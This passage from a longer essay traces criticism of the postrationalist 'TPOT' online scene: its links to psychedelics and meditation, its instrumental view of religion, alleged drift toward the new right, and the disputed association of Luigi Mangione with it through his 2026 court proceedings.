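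Yuan had firsthand experience of the institutions, having volunteered as an instructor at CFAR and done trial work at MIRI. Yuan showed some people a 20-page document containing the detailed case but did not publish it, so outsiders have the conclusion without most of the evidence. Brennan agrees that the mission can harm vulnerable people, but calls the rationalist community as a whole "remarkably functional".

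None of this clears TPOT, since a person can leave one unhealthy group and join another. But it complicates the accusations, because if people come to TPOT to recover, they will have brought some of the distress there with them. Yuan also did not conclude that groups were the problem, and in another comment rejected "individual rationality" and concluded, "It's group rationality or nothing."

### Psychedelics and half-learned meditation

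Pressman writes in *Why I'm Not A Postrat* that he has seen more than his "fair share of friends descend into psychosis and dysfunction" after too many psychedelics and half-understood meditation practices. This is serious first-hand testimony, but he gives no cases or numbers, and it's unclear how many of them were postrats.

Pressman also holds the rationalists partly responsible for how the movement started. In his account, they spent exhausting hours trying to correct the errors in each other's thinking. When good arguments failed, they concluded that something in the other person was blocking them, perhaps a trauma or a belief from childhood, and they turned to therapy and Buddhism to remove it. "Bias", which had once meant a flaw in how everybody's mind works, came to mean a personal problem. Pressman thinks the movement could hardly have developed in any other way. He says it would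 be "boneheaded" to recommend rationality as a replacement for these practices, because people had resorted to them after rationality had failed.

Yuan is more specific about how a practice can go wrong, in comments on circling, an exercise in which group members attend closely to how they are reacting to each other. Yuan had got a lot out of circling, though says that its effects depend on the facilitator. A skilled facilitator stays calm and helps people notice what sets off their feelings, while a less skilled one stirs the feelings up, leaves them unresolved and, in the worst case, can traumatise people again.

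Others say the scene helped them. mattiasinspace credits it with teaching him to treat his health issues as solvable and to face pain with more awareness. He also describes a mock tournament at the 2024 camp where people voted for the best method of healing, and "lifestyle changes" beat therapy with the drug MDMA to win. It is hard to attribute his improvement to TPOT, just as it is hard to attribute the breakdowns of Pressman's friends to meditation, because people in distress are more likely to try either.

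### Religion as a means to an end

Tara Isabella Burton took the scene's spirituality more seriously than most rationalists did, and criticised postrats for not taking it seriously enough. In The New Atlantis, she argues that they hunger for shared ritual but care about what it does for them, and treat its claims to truth as "irrelevant or obsolete". By that standard, going to church is equivalent to casting a love spell, joining an ecstatic dance class or taking psychedelic mushrooms, since each supplies some meaning.

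Burton's main source is Leah Libresco Sargeant, a former CFAR employee who writes about how rationalism led her to Catholicism. Sargeant imagines a postrat who notices that religious people are more satisfied with their lives and decides to "try doing religion like it's recreational drugs". She doesn't dismiss the need behind this. She says rationalists had a word for it, "pica", the compulsion to eat dirt or other things that aren't food, which is often a sign of poor nutrition. She asks what the hunger is for and whether people can aim it "at the right thing".

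Sarah Perry uses nearly the same image but comes to a different conclusion. Perry says no "One True Ritual Order" will last forever, but people may be able to discover the "micronutrients or vitamins" in ritual and supply them in other ways. Perry thinks the useful part of religion can be separated from any particular faith, whereas Sargeant's question implies that the hunger has a proper object and that a substitute would not satisfy it.

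Burton then argues that postrats have not escaped liberal individualism. If a ritual's truth doesn't matter, each person decides what it means and whether to keep it. She sees the same faith in human power in the rationalists' dream of abolishing death and the postrats' dream of integrating their hidden selves or experiencing oneness. In Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, the hero wants to discover the laws of magic and "become a god". Vogel, a postrat whom Burton interviewed, saw an implicit wish to become a god in Nietzsche, the occult and modern rationality, but declined to say on the record whether he shared it. One fictional character and one interviewee are thin evidence about two movements, but the comparison does explain how someone could move from one to the other without changing much.

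Burton's interviews count against the claim that postrats don't care about truth. Vogel, a pastor's son, lost his faith as a teenager in what he calls a vision of "God being sacrificed on the altar of truth". Tyler Alterman came to value intuition partly because he thought it was a powerful way to find out what is true. Chapman maintains that meaning is real but indefinite and has no eternal source. A Catholic would reject that, but it is a claim about whether religion is true. Burton's criticism is fairer to people who sample one practice after another than to the writers who supplied the theory.

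Other religious and conservative outlets took up Burton's article. Mosaic's *Silicon Valley's Pseudo-Religious Awakening* (2023) calls the awakening pseudo-religious in its title and describes the people involved as educated programmers and engineers, although Vogel had worked as a janitor. Mind Matters' *The Rational Magicians* (2023) asks whether anyone can experience real meaning in a godless world. Both rely on Burton's reporting, so they show that her criticism spread but add no evidence for it.

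### The sacred without violence

John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto whom many in the scene cite, gave Burton a more favourable account. He calls what they are doing a re-inventio, from a Latin word that means both "invent" and "discover". Established religions remain partners in this, he says, but no longer have a monopoly on the sacred. He also thinks the rationalists' idea of reason is far too narrow, because the ancient world tied reason to wisdom, ritual and the effort to become a different sort of person.

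This suggests an answer to the charge of using religion as a tool. A ritual that changes what a person can notice and understand may lead to truth as well as satisfaction. But "invent" and "discover" are very different when the question is whether God exists, and using one word for both does not answer Burton's objection.

Vervaeke largely agrees with her about individualism. He says that becoming wise takes a community that will "hang with you for a long time", preferably one with a tradition and a history. TPOT is poorly suited to providing this. mattiasinspace praises a scene in which teachers "come and go", and reports that its most influential members tend to see themselves as drifting away. Being easy to leave protects the scene well against becoming a cult, but it makes the long commitment Vervaeke describes less likely.

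A participant who tweets as @bigmastertroll told Burton that sacredness also leads to irrationality and war. He said that giving up some guaranteed meaning in return for choice, warm homes and less violence might be "a pretty good deal", even though postrats mourn the loss of enchantment. He summed up post-rationality as the question "how do you get the sacred without violence".

That is a good reason not to hand authority back to a church. It doesn't answer the objection about truth, because it still judges religion by its harms and benefits, which is what Burton said postrats do. An unbeliever may see nothing wrong with that, since a person who joins a ritual for the company, and says so, deceives nobody. The greater difficulty for postrats is practical, because some of religion's benefits may come from believing it, or from duties that people keep up even when they get nothing out of them.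 If so, somebody who tries religion like a drug would miss those benefits, and postrats could not extract Perry's vitamins from it.

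## Political drift: the new right, the "vibe shift" and the critics, 2021 to 2026

Burton's article about postrats and religion also started an argument about politics. Some left-wing readers thought it described people on their way to the new right, the American writers, activists and politicians who reject both liberalism and the older conservatism. This charge is easily confused with the "vibe shift", a phrase that came from a different scene and that commentators later used for a general turn to the right.

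### A phrase from downtown New York

The phrase "vibe shift" has been credited to two people. Sean Monahan, a trend forecaster, predicted one in his newsletter on 9 June 2021, according to *The forgotten history of the vibe shift* (2025) in The Carolinian, a student newspaper. Dylan Smith, in *Being and Dimes*, credits angelicism01, an anonymous author of ironic essays about the internet, who he says used the phrase in a tweet on 6 June. The author has since deleted the tweet, so outsiders cannot easily check this. Hypertextual Readings' *How to Read the Internet* sides against Monahan, arguing that he wrote up as a trend something an online community had already been through.

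The phrase "vibe shift" was at first about taste. The Cut, a New York magazine site, made it famous in February 2022 with an article on Monahan's prediction. *"Vibe shift" and the shifting meaning of "vibe"* (2022), by Robin James in It's Her Factory, quotes the article's definition of a vibe shift as the moment when "a once-dominant social wavelength starts to feel dated". One of Monahan's examples was the hipster giving way to the "hypebeast", who collects fashionable streetwear.

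The scene behind the phrase was Dimes Square, a few blocks of the Lower East Side popular with skateboarders and artists. Smith says people there admired transgression and treated posting online as art. A festival in late 2021 put "incelcore" musicians on the same bill as the film director John Waters. Smith also says many people in the scene cultivated illegibility to avoid sounding like LinkedIn or a university. Postrats also cultivated illegibility, and TPOT grew during the same pandemic, but Smith's history does not mention TPOT. The resemblance shows that both online scenes liked irony, but not that they shared members or politics.

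"Vibe shift" took on its political meaning later. James Duesterberg, in RealClearBooks' *Vibe Drift* (2025), traces the phrase from Dimes Square to a rejection of the "left-liberal consensus". By the time of Donald Trump's comeback, Washington commentators were using it to explain his victory. John Ganz, who calls himself "something of a Marxist", objects in Unpopular Front's *vibes cartel* that the phrase makes deliberate acts sound like natural events. He argues that very rich people with great control over the media changed sides, and pundits then reported a mysterious change of mood. He expected the mood to collapse eventually, like an overpriced stock.

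Ganz does not mention TPOT either. His argument concerns owners and columnists, not pseudonymous accounts that post about meditation. The drift he described had not reversed by March 2026, when Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* (2026) attacked a rising right-wing intelligentsia in the technology industry for serving open reactionaries. This criticism comes closer to TPOT, since many postrats work in technology or live near people who do, but it applies to a particular postrat only if that person did what it describes.

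### What left-wing readers saw in 2023

Some critics did have TPOT in mind. In May 2023 chavenet (2023), in *New Woo Review*, posted Burton's article to the discussion site MetaFilter, where most of the replies were hostile. Burton had given critics some of their material. In The New Atlantis she wrote that postrats share the rationalists' willingness to discuss nearly anything and their contempt for "wokeness", which they see as stifling debate. She added that progressive critics, whom she did not name, think this openness brings postrats "uncomfortably close" to right-wing circles.

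The most useful testimony in the thread comes from grobstein, a commenter who had spent time in or near TPOT and had blocked at least two of the accounts Burton mentions. grobstein found the scene's "friendliness to Nazism" very off-putting and gave Zero H. P. Lovecraft as the example. Another commenter, atoxyl, called that account "quite openly racist", but placed it in reactionary Twitter, which overlaps with the rationalists and the postrats. This fits Burton's figures, which show that the account had more than twice as many followers as eigenrobot, so much of its audience probably came from outside TPOT. The overlap is real, but it doesn't show how many postrats agreed with the account and how many read it for amusement or to keep an eye on it.

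A third commenter wrote, "It's a Nazi bar." The expression comes from a story about a bartender who throws out a polite customer wearing Nazi insignia. The bartender explains that if he lets the man stay, the man will bring friends, the other customers will leave, and the place will eventually become a Nazi bar. Tolerance changes who comes to the bar, even if the owner's opinions never change. But TPOT on Twitter has no formal membership and nobody who can throw people out, and grobstein thought it a little unfair to blame everyone else in such a loose group for its Nazi sympathisers.

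That defence is weaker than it looks. Anyone can stop following, quoting and joking with an account, as grobstein did, and if enough popular people do, the account loses its place in the scene. Gatherings also have organisers who sell the tickets. Curtis Yarvin's night at Vibecamp is better evidence for the critics than any follower count because the organisers could have refused him.

### Evola but no Marx

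Gerald Bostock, another MetaFilter user, accepted that an interest in Nietzsche, tarot or lost enchantment doesn't make someone a Nazi, because people have been drawn to such things since at least the mid-nineteenth century. But postrats say they borrow from the whole political spectrum, so Bostock asked why they read Julius Evola, an Italian occultist whom fascists admire, and Nick Land, a philosopher of the anti-democratic "Dark Enlightenment", when Karl Marx had written about the alienation of modern life in 1844. Marx seemed to be missing from their reading, as did the Frankfurt School, a group of German thinkers who applied his ideas to mass culture.

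If this is accurate, it is a good objection, because it judges the postrats by their own standard. But Bostock offered no reading list as evidence. In her article, Burton doesn't mention Land, and she mentions Evola only as an author read by Traditionalists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, whom she treats as part of a separate, openly fascist tendency at the edge of the new right. She does report that her interviewee Vogel was enthusiastic about Traditionalism, the esoteric school to which Evola belonged, and that it attracted others. But Vogel had also turned away from a career in conservative politics, so his interest in Traditionalism is weak evidence of how he votes.

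grobstein replied that some people in TPOT do read Marx on alienation and the Frankfurt School, as well as the French theorists Deleuze and Lacan. This disproves a total exclusion but leaves open the possibility of a strong tilt, and grobstein thought the core rationalist scene was much better "inoculated" against the radical left than against anything on the right. A commenter called Pope Guilty put this down to money: most of the people involved were white and worked in the technology industry, and they believed what suited their interests.

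Burton's history suggests another explanation. Rationalists cared so much about open debate that they put up with "the odd fascist, Nazi, or neoreactionary" in their comment sections, and one of the commenters was Yarvin, then writing as Mencius Moldbug. If postrats learned their tolerance there, it is older than TPOT, so the critics might be wrong to call it a drift even if they are right that it is dangerous.

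The harshest commenter, sagc, wrote that these people were either already on the far right or "priming themselves to become fascists". The thread contains no example of a postrat who became a fascist. grobstein knew thoughtful people in the scene who fitted neither description.

The journalist Max Read published a milder version under his own name in his newsletter in December 2024. He described a worldview, common among young men in technology, that mixes self-improvement, popular science and a belief that society is in decline. He called it "not left-wing, but not (yet) reactionary", and thought it could easily turn into extremism when life went badly. He considered TPOT closely related to it. His version is more plausible than sagc's because it describes a risk and doesn't assume that everyone is heading the same way, though he supports it only with general observation.

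### Alterman's metatribe

Tyler Alterman had described the scene's politics quite differently. In a Twitter thread in September 2020, he announced the "dawn of the metatribe", using a term he had heard on a podcast by Peter Limberg. He claimed the metatribe was not left, right or centre. He later told Burton that its members were "allergic to political ideology", and she called them political magpies.

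Alterman's description and the critics' could both be correct, because people who pick up ideas eclectically can still take most of them from one side. Someone may hold no ideology, support public healthcare and dislike diversity training, yet spend every evening arguing with the left because the people around him complain about it. Alterman was also a member describing his own friends at a hopeful moment, and the metatribe was wider than TPOT. Burton says it included rationalists, self-described metamodernists, and accounts that just post good memes. Rao, who kept his political distance from TPOT, evidently thought it had some kind of politics.

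Measuring a drift would require comparing the same people's opinions at two dates. Burton's article and the MetaFilter thread both date from spring 2023, so they cover only one. The Community Archive, a collection of tweets that users volunteer, could supply the comparison because it includes posts from earlier years. A researcher would still have to separate people who changed their minds from newcomers who already held different views. People who regret their old politics may also be the least willing to share their tweets.

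### Endorsements and money

An endorsement would be stronger evidence than a shared follower or a shared dislike of wokeness. Burton quotes no postrat who supports a new-right politician or programme. Yarvin appears in christineist's list of TPOT lore, but that is not an endorsement, since the list only records what people talked about.

Burton reports that Peter Thiel, the investor and Republican donor, gave over $1 million to Yudkowsky's institute and also funded Leverage Research. That money went to the rationalists, and many postrats define themselves by having left the rationalist world, so the grants do not make them Thiel's clients. The critics would have a much stronger case if Thiel or someone like him had paid for TPOT's gatherings, or regularly hired new-right writers from among its members.

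### Criticism from the right

Burton's complaint about individualism is partly political, since she faults postrats for remaining too liberal. One MetaFilter commenter pointed out that the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a socially conservative group, founded The New Atlantis.

Some of Burton's left-wing readers agreed with her more than they may have realised. One wrote that postrats want the benefits of belonging to something greater while keeping the privileges of "a libertarian loner who owes nobody nothing". Another compared Perry's search for the vitamins in ritual to the way companies sell mindfulness and yoga. Burton thinks the missing obligation is to a tradition and perhaps to God, while these readers meant an obligation to other people.

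Burton accuses the new right of "atavistic pessimism" and was not recruiting for it. She thinks the metatribe's way of asking questions, at its best, leads beyond both that pessimism and liberal optimism. New-right activists might well find Alterman's refusal to take a side evasive, but Burton quotes none who said so. Her article comes closest when it reports that Zero H. P. Lovecraft rejects the postrat label, but it doesn't explain why.

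### Luigi Mangione and the "grey tribe"

On 4 December 2024 a gunman shot Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a Manhattan hotel. Five days later police in Pennsylvania arrested Luigi Mangione, a 26-year-old former data engineer. Reporters went through his Twitter, Reddit and Goodreads accounts, and Robert Evans, a journalist who covers extremism, wrote that Mangione looked like the "first grey tribe shooter".

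The grey tribe is Scott Alexander's name for people in neither of America's main political camps. His half-joking description includes libertarian politics, atheism in the style of Richard Dawkins, and reading lots of blogs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The mysterious ideology of Luigi Mangione* (2024), other observers called Mangione "TPOT adjacent". The two labels don't fit together very well, because the atheism Alexander lists is one of the things postrats had tired of.

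The evidence was mostly whom Mangione followed and what he shared. He followed the podcaster Joe Rogan, the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the liberal columnist Ezra Klein and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. None of the accounts Read picks out as typical belongs to Perry, Chapman, Rao or eigenrobot. Mangione did have some ideas in common with TPOT. He reposted complaints about wokeness, and Dodds (2024), in *The 'grey tribe' leanings of alleged murderer Mangione*, describes him as secular but in favour of religion on Darwinian grounds. That view resembles the postrats' interest in what religion does for people, though plenty of others have reached it without hearing of TPOT.

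Mangione's correspondence suggests that he was short of company. In May 2024 he spoke by video for two hours with Gurwinder Bhogal, a writer whose newsletter he paid for. He complained that the people around him were on a "different wavelength" and urged Bhogal to set up group calls about rationalism, Stoicism and effective altruism, which never happened. TPOT had many group chats, so an active member would hardly have needed a stranger to arrange such calls. Bhogal also rejected attempts to place Mangione politically, saying that he was left-wing on some issues and right-wing on others.

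Some people in TPOT wondered whether to count him as one of their own, though their answer wouldn't show whether he had ever thought about TPOT. Others made fun of the labels. One Twitter user joked about getting thrown out of the family group chat for explaining that the killer wasn't a far-left radical but "right wing tpot adjacent".

The writers who knew these subcultures best were careful not to blame them for the killing. Read said that none of this explained it, and thought a mental break, possibly related to back pain, was much more likely to have played a part than self-improvement podcasts. Dodds found little evidence that the worldview had inspired the murder and noted that its thinkers rarely preach armed revolt. Evans wrote that Mangione's interests were "incredibly common among young men". That is a strong reason to doubt the connection, since a huge number of men share those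 interests and never hurt anyone.

Other coverage shows how easily readers can misread this material. The New Republic quoted a passage from Mangione's review of the Unabomber's manifesto that defends violence as necessary for survival. The Los Angeles Times reported that he called the Unabomber "rightfully imprisoned" and closed the review by quoting a Reddit user on burning companies down. The quotation he chose is disturbing and more relevant to the murder than his interest in birth rates, but it came from Reddit, and the Unabomber is not a postrat author. The association with rationalism still spread. Ingram later added a note about Mangione to *How did Rationalism lead to the creation of a murder cult?*, a newsletter about the Zizians that had originally left him out.

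On 14 August 2026, Mangione admitted in federal court that he had shot Thompson and pleaded guilty to two charges of stalking resulting in death (Miller, 2026, *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month*). Judge Margaret Garnett is due to sentence him on 18 December, and he could receive life in prison. He cannot receive the death penalty in the federal case because Garnett dismissed two other charges in January (Gibbs, 2026, *Luigi Mangione faces deadline exactly two years after Brian Thompson shot*).

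New York State still wants to try Luigi Mangione for murder. His lawyers argue that a second trial would punish him twice for one act, while the Manhattan district attorney maintains that stalking and murder involve different misconduct (ABC News, *Luigi Mangione's attorneys push double jeopardy claim in court filing*, 2026). A state judge will hear the arguments on 10 December.

On 5 December the defence asked the federal court for a sentence of 25 years. ABC News' *Luigi Mangione's defense argues for sentence no more than 25 years* (2026) reports his lawyers' explanation that a surfing injury left Mangione in constant pain, that he considered suicide, and that when he searched online for people in the same position, he found many stories of insurers obstructing treatment. His sister blames mental illness. Lawyers seeking a shorter sentence have reason to stress his suffering over his beliefs,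 but their account is consistent with the document police reportedly found on him, which complains about UnitedHealthcare's profits and the cost of American healthcare.
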